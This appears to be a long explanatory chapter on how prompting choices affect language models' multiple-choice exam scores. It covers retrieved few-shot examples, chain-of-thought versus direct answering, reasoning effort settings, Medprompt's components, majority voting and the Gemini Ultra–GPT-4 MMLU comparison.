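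Models do repeat answers from their examples. When Zhao and colleagues had the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 complete factual statements after four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of those four answers, although repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. A stronger model would probably link bleeding gums to vitamin C despite the neighbour. An embedding search might also find the example about the student if its encoder places the signs of scurvy close together, but it could just as easily match the shared wording.

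### Why similar examples can lack variety

A top-k search scores each example separately. If one question in the pool closely matches the test question, others that closely resemble it will too, so the prompt can fill up with near-copies. Eight versions of one question take up as much space as eight different questions but give the model little more information than one would.

This seems to have happened on SQuAD, a reading test in which many questions share the same passage. LLM-R often retrieved several questions about one passage. LLaMA 7B scored 57.3% with LLM-R's examples, compared with 64.1% with random ones, and another round of training LLM-R lowered the score to 52.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples' lack of variety lowered the scores, but they did not test this with more varied examples.

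Similar examples also tend to share an answer. This can help in classification, because a review that resembles the test review probably has the same label. In a multiple-choice exam, the letter of the right answer depends only on how someone arranged the options. If all the retrieved examples happen to have the answer C, majority label bias pushes the model towards C regardless of which option is right.

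Some search methods therefore choose examples as a set. One approach divides the pool into k clusters and takes the best match from each. Another, maximal marginal relevance, chooses one example at a time and penalises those that resemble an earlier choice:

score(e) = λ × similarity(e, test question) − (1 − λ) × highest similarity(e, any example already chosen)

The evaluator sets λ between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the search has already chosen the example most similar to the test question. One remaining candidate has a similarity of 0.88 to the test question and 0.95 to the chosen example, so it scores 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035. Another has a similarity of 0.70 to the test question and 0.40 to the chosen example, so it scores 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15. The second candidate goes into the prompt, even though it is less similar to the test question.

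Wang and colleagues also tested whether variety helps without similarity to the test question. They used the same eight examples, taken from different clusters of the pool, for every question. The average score over the 30 tasks was 57.0%, slightly less than the 57.9% with random examples.

### Whether examples still help newer models

Much of this evidence comes from base models. An instruction-tuned model can often do the task from the instruction alone, so it may gain less from examples, as the chat version of Llama 2 70B did in the tests by Liévin and colleagues.

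Cheng and colleagues studied this on GSM8K and MATH with newer instruction-tuned models, including Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. They applied the corrected extraction rule to every prompt. They compared a zero-shot step-by-step prompt with prompts containing eight examples, chosen in seven ways that included random selection, nearest neighbours and maximal marginal relevance. The zero-shot prompt did as well or better in most cases. When they varied the number of examples, the few improvements over zero-shot on GSM8K were only about 0.2 points.

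Examples with solutions written by two strong models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than the usual examples but beat the zero-shot prompt in only a few settings. The Qwen2.5 models seemed not to use the examples much, since replacing half of the text in them with "XXX" usually made little difference.

Older and weaker models did benefit from examples. Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the small Llama 3.2 1B all scored clearly higher with them, even though the corrected rule had removed any advantage from format. The examples presumably supplied reasoning steps that these models could not produce alone.

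It is uncertain how far this carries over to multiple-choice exams, because GSM8K and MATH have no answer options and depend more on calculation than on recalled facts. A solved question about scurvy could still help a strong model that fails to recall the fact, just as a retrieved passage could. Evidence from multiple-choice tests is limited. *ZeroTuning* (2025) tested zero, one and two examples on four question sets, including MMLU and AQuA, a set of algebra problems with answer options. Scores improved with examples on most of the four, and the paper suggests this is probably because examples make patterns clearer and improve output formatting.

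Whether few-shot examples help also depends on the instruction. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025) tested whether models could tell when two claims need the same fact-check. Few-shot prompts usually did better than zero-shot prompts with a single instruction, but zero-shot prompts did better in almost every setting when the prompt combined several instructions.

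Few-shot examples do not always help, even with newer base models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared zero-shot and few-shot step-by-step prompts for five base models on GSM8K and on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The paper concludes that examples help base models too, but its scores rose in five of the ten comparisons and fell in the other five. On MedCalc, Qwen3 8B rose from 52.1% to 72.4%, while a 3-billion-weight Llama fell from 62.1% to 46.4%. These scores count a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is right, whereas an exam normally measures how often a single attempt is right.

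## Answering directly or step by step

Even without solved examples, an evaluator can get a model to reason before it answers. The reasoning it writes before choosing a letter can change its answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### Why writing out steps can help

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. With a direct prompt, it has to get from the question to the answer letter in a single pass through its network. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning first, it makes 200 more passes, and each token becomes part of the input for the passes that follow. The model can then use a number it worked out in the first line when it writes the third.

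Two questions show when this matters. The dosing question is invented, and the other is the sailor question from earlier.

| | Arithmetic question | Recall question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A patient weighs 68 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kg each day, in three equal doses. The liquid contains 85 mg per ml. How much is one dose? | A sailor without fresh food for months has bleeding gums. Which nutrient is lacking? |
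| Options | (A) 3 ml (B) 4 ml (C) 5 ml (D) 12 ml | (A) Iron (B) Vitamin C (C) Iodine (D) Vitamin D |
| Written steps | 68 × 15 = 1,020 mg a day; 1,020 ÷ 3 = 340 mg a dose; 340 ÷ 85 = 4 ml | Bleeding gums and no fresh food suggest scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C |
| What a direct answer requires | Three calculations in one pass, each using the result of the one before | One well-known association |

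A model that answers the dosing question directly may skip a step and choose 12 ml, the amount for the whole day. The sailor question takes few steps. A model that has learned what scurvy looks like can choose B at once, and writing out steps probably won't supply that fact to a model that hasn't learned it.

Reasoning can also help with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) studies facts that a model has stored but fails to produce when asked directly. For example, a model that can't name the club where Oasis played its first show, the Boardwalk, may recall it after writing about the band's early days in Manchester. The paper concludes that recovering such facts is the main way reasoning helps with factual questions.

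Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* that the written steps carry useful information. They gave Jev, a model that picks an option without writing anything, roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning written by seven other models. Jev's accuracy rose from 66.7% with the question alone to about 76% with the end of a finished chain of reasoning. The reasoning corrected Jev's answer in 14.4% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 5.2%. Some chains state their answer outright, so part of the gain comes from copying.

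The useful part of the reasoning came at different points on different exams. On MedXpertQA, a hard set of medical questions, the first tenth of the reasoning raised Jev's accuracy by 8.6 points. On GPQA Diamond, the first tenth changed accuracy by only −0.4 points, while the end of the finished chain added 10.9. This may be because medical chains often begin by naming the likely diagnosis, whereas a physics or chemistry calculation doesn't produce a result until it is nearly done.

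### How reasoning can spoil an answer

A mistake in an early line becomes a premise for the lines that follow. If a solution needs n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p and never corrects itself, then

probability that every step is right = pⁿ

If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that every step is correct is 86% for three steps and 60% for ten. Reasoning models do better than this because they often go back and check their steps, but a simple step-by-step prompt does not guarantee any checking.

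*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives examples from MedGemma 4B, the small medical model that Buskila also tested. In a question about organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the poison and correctly named atropine as the antidote, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. In another case, it gave the right answer, candidiasis, to a direct prompt. With a step-by-step prompt, it noted that tuberculosis is rare in children and then chose tuberculosis.

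On the 4,183 development questions of MedMCQA, MedGemma scored 47.6% with a direct prompt and 41.9% with a step-by-step prompt. The equation used earlier for retrieved passages also applies here, with reasoning in place of passages. Reasoning corrected 512 of about 2,190 wrong answers (r = 23%) but changed 750 of about 1,990 right answers to wrong ones (h = 38%), for a net loss of 238 correct answers.

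Some of that loss may come from the test settings. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every response to 256 tokens, or roughly 1,000 characters, and marked a response wrong if their software found no letter in it. A long chain of reasoning could reach the limit before giving an answer. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how many of the 750 spoiled answers were reasoning errors.

Models trained to reason can also run out of tokens, even with larger limits. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) allowed five such models 4,096 tokens per MMLU question, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses were cut off before the reasoning was finished. Even with the best text-search rule for each model, the software found no answer in 31% of the unfinished responses from Qwen3 32B and 55% of those from the smaller R1-Qwen3 8B.

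A model can also finish its reasoning without settling on one option, as InstructGPT did in almost half of its wrong MedQA chains. In *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2024) found that some questions in popular benchmarks have more than one reasonable answer, and that the more advanced models tended to point this out and decline to choose. A prompt for a direct answer would have pushed them to pick a letter, which might have matched the answer key.

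Longer reasoning creates more opportunities for all of these failures. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, asked Qwen2.5 7B for reasoning of 100 to 600 words on four sets of medical questions. Accuracy rose until about 200 to 300 words and then fell. Qwen2.5 7B is a small model without special training in long reasoning, so the best length for a reasoning model could be quite different.

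### The early results and the exceptions to them

Step-by-step prompting became known for its results on arithmetic. In 2022 experiments by Wei and colleagues, eight worked examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from about 18% to 57% on the word problems of GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to raise the score of a version of InstructGPT from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems. Neither set has answer options, and nearly every question takes several calculations.

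Many evaluators then used step-by-step prompts for questions of every kind. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether the gains had carried over so widely. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with direct ones, for a total of 1,218 comparisons.

Step-by-step prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues do not count that difference as an advantage for reasoning, because a step-by-step prompt uses much more computation. A fairer test would give the direct prompt the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts.

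Published papers may favour tasks where a method works, so the team also ran their own tests of 14 models, some downloadable and some commercial, on 20 datasets. They adapted the answer-extraction rule for each model and dataset so that it failed on few responses, and they checked that the direct prompts produced the answer early. They used greedy decoding throughout.

Step-by-step reasoning improved scores most on math problems, where the largest gains over direct answering for a single model were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made almost no difference on the school science exams ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge or on reading questions from the American law school admission test. Adding solved examples to the prompt did little to change which tasks benefited.

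However, on the 13 datasets that were not mainly mathematics or formal logic, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Of those 59, 26 came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are supposed to test knowledge, and another 16 came from two datasets whose questions were designed to need several steps.

### The equals sign

To find out why MMLU and MMLU-Pro were exceptions, Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. On the rest, step-by-step and direct answers scored almost the same.

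A small share of the questions can produce nearly all of the gain:

overall gain = s × g₁ + (1 − s) × g₀

Suppose 20% of an exam's questions contain an equals sign, and answering step by step raises the score by 15 points on those questions and 0.2 points on the others. The overall gain is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0.2, or about 3.2 points, and 95% of it comes from the questions with an equals sign. A reader who sees only the overall figure might conclude that reasoning helps a little with every subject.

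The sorting rule is crude. A model is more likely to write an equals sign when it reasons, so the method being tested partly determines which group a question falls into. An evaluator also cannot apply the rule until the model has responded. But the result matches the two sample questions above, since the dosing question produces three equals signs and the sailor question none. It also fits the 2022 medical results, where "Let's think step by step" added about a point or less to the MedQA scores of InstructGPT and Codex.

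Sprague and colleagues then looked at which part of a calculation benefits from working step by step. Solving a word problem involves turning the text into equations (planning) and working them out (execution). They had models write a plan as a short computer program and then finish the problem by answering straight away, working through the program step by step, or running it on a computer.

On many of the datasets, having a plan did not account for most of the gain. Models also had to work through the plan in writing, and running it as a program usually raised scores further. Written reasoning therefore seems to act as a rather unreliable substitute for a calculator.

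A model might write less without losing accuracy if it reasoned step by step only on questions that need it. Zhan and colleagues tested this with two small models that chose whether to reason on each medical question. Compared with always reasoning, accuracy changed by −2.9 to +0.2 points in seven of eight tests and rose by 5.7 points in the other, which had only 244 questions. The models usually wrote less, in one case 47% less. The study has no scores for always answering directly, so it is unclear how much the remaining reasoning helped.

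### Asking newer models to reason

How much a step-by-step prompt helps also depends on the model. In early 2023, Hebenstreit and colleagues tested six models with a direct prompt and nine kinds of step-by-step prompt on 198 questions from six datasets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. They scored agreement with the answer key on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4, the strongest model, scored 0.71 with the direct prompt, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.83 with a longer version of that sentence. The averages across all six models for the same three prompts were 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, and those differences are well within the margin of error.

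By 2025, asking a model to "think step by step" seemed to matter less. Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the prompt on newer models. According to Sadanandan and Behzadan's summary of the result, the gains have shrunk and can reverse on some tasks. One likely reason is that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already write out steps by default on reasoning problems, as Sprague and colleagues note, so adding the prompt changes very little. To measure whether the steps themselves help, rather than the prompt, an evaluator has to make the model answer without them.

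The difference can still be large when evaluators do prevent models from writing out steps before a direct answer. *WearableQA* (2026) has multiple-choice questions about health data from wearable devices. Step-by-step prompts raised Claude Opus 4.6's score over direct prompts by up to 27 points on questions about a single signal, such as heart rate, and by up to 14 points on questions that combine signals. Downloadable models gained only two or three points on average. Questions about sensor readings presumably involve a lot of counting and comparing, so the large gains are consistent with what Sprague and colleagues found.

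Step-by-step prompts also reduced a bias towards particular answer letters in that test. With direct prompts, the small Llama 3.2 3B chose the same letter 51% of the time, though each of the ten letters was correct equally often. It spread its answers almost evenly across the letters when prompted to reason step by step.

### Reasoning mode against non-reasoning mode

Models can also be trained to reason, which goes further than prompting them to. Jo and colleagues compared direct and step-by-step answers on MMLU for three Qwen3 models and two 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model.

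| Model | No reasoning, letter with the highest probability | With reasoning, letter found by text search | With reasoning, letter with the highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 78.4% | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.7% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.0% | 64.8% | 68.8% |
| R1-Qwen3 8B | 66.2% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

Jo and colleagues measure the effect of reasoning as the difference between the first two columns of scores, which is 3.7 points for Qwen3 32B and 11.8 for R1-Llama 8B. But the two columns also use different scoring methods. One takes the most probable letter, which always gives an answer, while the other searches the model's text for an answer and can fail to find one.

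The last column comes from another experiment in the same paper and allows a fairer comparison. After the model has reasoned, the software gives it the question and its own reasoning, adds "Answer:", and takes the most probable letter. By this measure, reasoning adds 8.7 points for Qwen3 32B and 15.8 for R1-Llama 8B. The text search had detected less than half of the gain for Qwen3 32B. The comparison is still imperfect because the extra step gives the model another chance to change its answer.

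The two R1 models' scores without reasoning may also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. R1-Llama 8B is built on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 68.9% on MMLU without passages in the tests by Lyu and colleagues. Without reasoning, R1-Llama scored only 53.0%. The prompts differed, but the 16-point gap suggests that the extra training made the model worse at answering directly, and that some of the apparent gain from reasoning only makes up for this.

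MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so gains of 9 to 16 points are larger than one would expect from Sprague and colleagues' results. Their conclusion applies to models prompted to reason, and they suggested that models with more training in reasoning might do better on other kinds of question. Jo and colleagues do not break down their scores by subject, so the mathematical questions may again account for much of the gain.

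### Effort settings

Many reasoning models have effort settings with names such as none, low, medium, high and max. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways developers produce these settings. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to a keyword in the prompt. Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for exceeding a token budget, and Thinking Machines trained Inkling with a penalty for each token. A setting such as "high" is therefore not equivalent across models.

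Sun and colleagues tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, with four attempts at each of the 198 questions. The table gives the average accuracy for seven of the models. The top setting is called "xhigh" for the GPT and Claude models and "max" for the others.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Top setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
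| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.7% | – | – | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Inkling | 67.4% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 84.2% | – | 91.5% | 94.3% |

Every model scored best at its highest setting, but the gains shrank as the setting increased. For the three GPT-5.6 models, moving from none to low accounted for 68% to 80% of the total improvement. The 95% confidence intervals extend about three to six points on either side of each score, so a difference of one or two points between neighbouring settings could be chance.

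The choice of reasoning setting can also decide which model scores higher. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 90.0% at its top setting, about the same as the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at low or medium. Claude Sonnet 5 beat GPT-5.6 Luna by almost 18 points with reasoning off, but the two tied at their top settings.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling scored slightly lower at low reasoning effort than at none, possibly because of the prompt. The prompt, from OpenAI's simple-evals testing scripts, tells the model to think step by step before answering. A model with its reasoning mode off can still write its steps in the visible response, so the "none" setting is closer to step-by-step prompting than to direct answering. At low effort, a model might reason briefly and then skip the visible steps.

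When Sun and colleagues raised Inkling's reasoning effort from low to medium, it solved 21 more questions at least once in four attempts, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. The extra reasoning did not necessarily cause those failures, because a model with a 40% chance of getting a question right on each attempt will fail four times in a row 13% of the time.

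Wang and colleagues also measured effort on medical exams, using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. The table gives its accuracy, followed by the average number of tokens it wrote per question. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

| Effort | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% (123) | 53.4% (89) | 91.4% (66) | 42.4% (69) |
| Low | 85.1% (559) | 65.0% (384) | 95.0% (176) | 53.4% (331) |
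| Medium | 88.1% (1,207) | 69.0% (658) | 95.4% (243) | 53.2% (593) |
| High | 88.1% (2,006) | 67.1% (1,071) | 95.6% (311) | 53.0% (924) |

A small amount of reasoning raised scores a lot, including on the medical exams. On MedXpertQA, low effort added 11 points. High effort used almost three times as many tokens as low effort but got two fewer of the 500 questions right. MedQA had less room for improvement, but low effort still reduced the number of wrong answers from 43 to 25. Few medical questions involve equations, so these gains are some evidence that trained reasoning helps with more than arithmetic, perhaps by helping the model recall facts or weigh the options.

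The drop in accuracy at high reasoning effort can be more than chance. *MemoReason* (2026) tested gpt-oss 20b on questions about a supplied text, unlike a usual exam. The model's accuracy on questions about real facts rose from 90.8% at low effort to 94.3% at medium, then fell to 92.7% at high. Both changes were statistically significant.

An evaluator can also impose a budget by stopping the model after a set number of tokens and requiring it to answer with a letter. Wang and colleagues did this with seven reasoning models on five exams (the four above and MMLU-Pro). If a model had already finished, they kept its answer.

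| Token limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% |
| 500 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% |
| 2,000 | 73.1% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% |
| 8,000 | 76.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% |
| No cut | 76.9% |

Averaged across exams, the first 500 tokens produced about half of the total gain, and tokens after the first 8,000 added less than a point. The effect of length differed widely between exams. A limit of 1,500 tokens lowered the score by only one point on MedQA, where most responses were short anyway, but by 15 points on GPQA Diamond.

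Interrupting a model lowers its score more than asking it to be brief. GPT-6 Luna averaged 559 tokens on GPQA Diamond at low effort and scored only three points below its best. The comparison is rough because it involves different models. A model asked to be brief can plan a shorter solution, while an interrupted one may stop in the middle of a calculation.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only if the first answer fails a check. On GPQA Diamond, this matched or beat the highest setting for every model and cut costs by a median of 41.5%. It works well for tasks such as programming, where a user can test the result. On an exam, however, the check is the answer key. A model that guessed at random on each retry would still correctly answer a quarter of the questions it had missed, so a score obtained this way is not comparable with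 one from a single attempt.

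## Combined prompting methods before and after reasoning models

Before developers trained models to reason at length, evaluators got the highest exam scores by combining several techniques in one procedure. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called ensemble refinement. Google researchers built it for Med-PaLM 2, a model they had fine-tuned on medical questions. The model first writes 11 chains of thought for a question. It then receives the question again with all 11 and writes a revised explanation and answer. It runs this second stage 33 times in total, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one, so each question needs 44 calls to the model.

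With five solved examples, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA. Examples with written reasoning and a vote over 11 answers raised the score to 83.7%, and ensemble refinement raised it to 85.4%. On PubMedQA, however, ensemble refinement scored 75.0%, lower than the 79.2% from the plain five-example prompt.

### Medprompt step by step

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to beat Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 and better prompting, without any fine-tuning. Their procedure, Medprompt, starts with a preparation stage that the evaluator runs once:

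1. An embedding model turns every training question into a vector.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each of these questions.
3. The software compares the answer with the key. If it is right, the question, its vector and the reasoning go into a pool of examples. If it is wrong, the software discards the question.

The remaining steps apply to each test question:

4. The embedding model turns the test question into a vector, and the software finds the five questions in the pool with the highest cosine similarity to it.
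5. The prompt shows those five questions with their reasoning and answers, followed by the test question.
6. The software shuffles the test question's options, and GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer. This happens five times, with a new shuffle each time.
7. The option with the most votes is the final answer.

The answer options are shuffled because models tend to favour certain letters. If GPT-4 favours B, that preference helps a different option in each shuffle, so it is less likely to decide the vote.

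The check in step 3 removes reasoning that leads to a wrong answer but keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one. A random guess on a four-option question would pass a quarter of the time. The check also tends to remove the hardest questions, so the pool has fewer examples of the kind GPT-4 most often gets wrong.

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt, compared with 81.4% with five fixed examples. That cut wrong answers from about 237 to 125. Its score also rose from 72.4% to 79.1% on MedMCQA and from 75.2% to 82.0% on PubMedQA. Using 20 examples and 11 votes added only another 0.4 points on MedQA, or about five questions.

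Nothing in the procedure is specific to medicine. The team tried it on eight other sets of exam questions, in subjects including law, accounting, philosophy and nursing. It beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points on these sets and 7.1 points on the medical sets.

Some of the 8.8-point rise on MedQA may come from the model rather than the prompt. The 81.4% score came from the first release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) note in *From Medprompt to o1* that the Medprompt score came from GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 version. Versions of GPT-4 could differ by several points on this exam. Singhal and colleagues list 86.1%, also with five examples, for a base version that OpenAI did not put into production.

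### What each part contributed

Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the change on MedQA. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and solved examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. Together, the three added 7.8 points, 1 point less than the difference between the two headline scores.

These figures depend on the order in which the team added the parts. Suppose a model has these invented scores:

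| Prompt | One answer | Vote over five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 80% |
| Step-by-step | 84% | 87% |

If the evaluator adds reasoning first, reasoning contributes 4 points and the vote 3, but if the vote comes first, reasoning contributes all 7. This is realistic because a vote over direct answers barely changed Vicuna's score in tests by Liévin and colleagues. An evaluator can instead average each part's contribution over every possible order. This average, called the Shapley value, is 5.5 points for reasoning and 1.5 for the vote in this example. Three parts would require testing eight combinations, which Nori and colleagues left for later work. They describe their figures as approximations.

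With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when the examples used explanations that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9% when they used explanations GPT-4 had written itself.

GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed than the experts'. One question asks which muscle would help correct a problem with the fourth and fifth ribs. The expert notes that the pectoralis minor is the only listed muscle that starts from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 first names the muscle mainly responsible, notes that it is not among the options, and then explains how the pectoralis minor could help. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's style may suit its strengths, or that the experts' reasoning may rest on assumptions that don't hold for every question. Length alone could also explain the gap, because examples with longer reasoning lead the model to write more.

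Retrieving similar examples and adding the shuffled vote together raised the score from 86.9% to 90.2%, the full Medprompt result. If the vote accounts for 2.2 of those 3.3 points, retrieval added roughly 1.1 points, or 14 questions. Retrieval may therefore have contributed the least of Medprompt's parts, although it is the most elaborate.

Trying many prompts on the same questions can produce a prompt that works well only on those questions. To avoid this, Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until the prompt was final. Averaged over nine datasets, Medprompt scored 91.3% on these "eyes-off" questions and 90.6% on the rest. The similar scores are good evidence that they did not overfit the prompt, but cannot rule out that GPT-4 was trained on the questions, which would raise both scores.

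### Why voting helps, and when it does not

Suppose a model answers a question five times, and each answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are right is

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If each of five independent answers has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. This figure adds the probabilities of the 10 ways that exactly three answers can be right, the 5 ways that exactly four can be right, and the one way that all five can be right.

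The right option can also win without a majority. If two of five answers are right and the other three all differ, two votes are enough. On a four-option question where the wrong answers fall evenly on the other three options and a random pick settles ties, the vote is right about 91% of the time. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) make the general point in *Which Answers Agree?* that how well voting works depends on both the number of right answers in a sample and which wrong answers agree with each other.

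In practice, the answers come from the same model and usually the same prompt, so they share errors. The table shows how these shared errors change the result for four imaginary exams. A single answer scores 70% on each exam, and the last column gives the chance that at least three of five answers are right.

| How often the model is right | One answer | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time on every question | 70% | 84% |
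| 90% of the time on half the questions, 50% on the other half | 70% | 75% |
| Always on 70% of the questions, never on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| Always on half the questions, 40% of the time on the other half | 70% | 66% |

In the last row, voting lowers accuracy. On the harder half of the exam, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but at least three of five answers are right only 32% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same option, adding more votes lowers accuracy further.

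Voting over more answers improves accuracy on a question if the right answer is the model's most likely one and there are enough votes. It does not help on every question, contrary to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that accuracy always improves as the number of votes grows. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected at least 64 answers to each GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

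Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by no more than the model's original chance of getting it right, which was often small, while accuracy on a few questions rose by 60 points or more. Both models scored not far above guessing, so their most likely answer was often wrong. Voting should lower accuracy on fewer questions for a model that gets most of them right.

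### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, procedures like these became part of a public contest between companies. Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% on MMLU, making it the first to pass the human expert level of 89.8%. The main text of *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the model, compares this with a previous best of 86.4%. That was GPT-4's score with five examples, while Gemini Ultra's score came from sampling 32 chains of thought per question. The results table in the same report has both kinds of score for both models:

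| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.04% | 87.29% |

GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points when both were given five examples, and Gemini Ultra led by about the same margin when both used 32 chains of thought. A reader who saw only Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with 32 chains of thought and GPT-4's 86.4% with five examples would see a 3.6-point lead for Gemini Ultra and not know that it depended on the prompting method.

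Gemini Ultra's procedure took the most common answer among the 32 chains only if the share of chains giving it was above a threshold. Otherwise, it used the model's greedy answer, generated without reasoning. Google chose the threshold using validation questions.

*Gemini* reports that the model scored 84.0% with greedy answers, 85.0% with a vote over 32 chains of thought and 90.0% with the rule that chose between them, so the rule accounted for most of the gain. For the rule to add five points to the vote, the greedy answer must have been right and the vote wrong on at least 700 questions (5% of the exam). The two methods therefore made many different mistakes, and low agreement among the chains was a useful sign that the vote was unreliable.

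Microsoft responded to Gemini Ultra's MMLU score on 12 December 2023 in *Steering at the Frontier*. GPT-4 with the original Medprompt scored 89.1% on MMLU, and raising the number of votes from five to 20 increased this to 89.56%. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a rule that used GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer to pick the final one. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%, which was 0.06 percentage points above Gemini Ultra, or about eight of MMLU's 14,079 questions. Outsiders could not immediately repeat the test because it needed token probabilities that OpenAI did not yet offer publicly.

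Google's table compared scores from different procedures on the word problems of GSM8K as well as on MMLU. Gemini Ultra's GSM8K score (94.4%) came from a vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's (92.0%) involved fine-tuning and five worked examples. Microsoft reported 95.27% for GPT-4 on GSM8K with a simple zero-shot prompt.

### o1-preview without the extra prompting

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Two months later, Nori and colleagues published tests of whether Medprompt's techniques still helped.

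| Exam | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU, college medicine | 85.6% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

With a plain prompt, o1-preview beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on most of the exams, and it did very well on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training cutoff. On MedQA, o1-preview scored 96.0%, with only 51 wrong answers. The team suspects that some of these reflect mistakes in the exam, so there may have been little room left to improve.

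"From Medprompt to o1" also tested Medprompt's parts separately on o1-preview, running each test three times because the model's answers vary. Adding five solved examples clearly lowered the MedQA score. On the other exams, examples raised some scores and lowered others, with a slight drop on average. A more detailed description of the task helped a little. The only technique that improved the score on every exam was asking each question several times with the options shuffled and taking the most common answer.

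The prompt could also change how much the model reasoned. One version described an emergency and asked for the fastest possible answer. Another told the model to take as much time as it needed and said the user would be "very sad" about a hasty mistake. The second led to more hidden reasoning and generally to higher accuracy. These prompts had much the same effect as the effort settings in later models.

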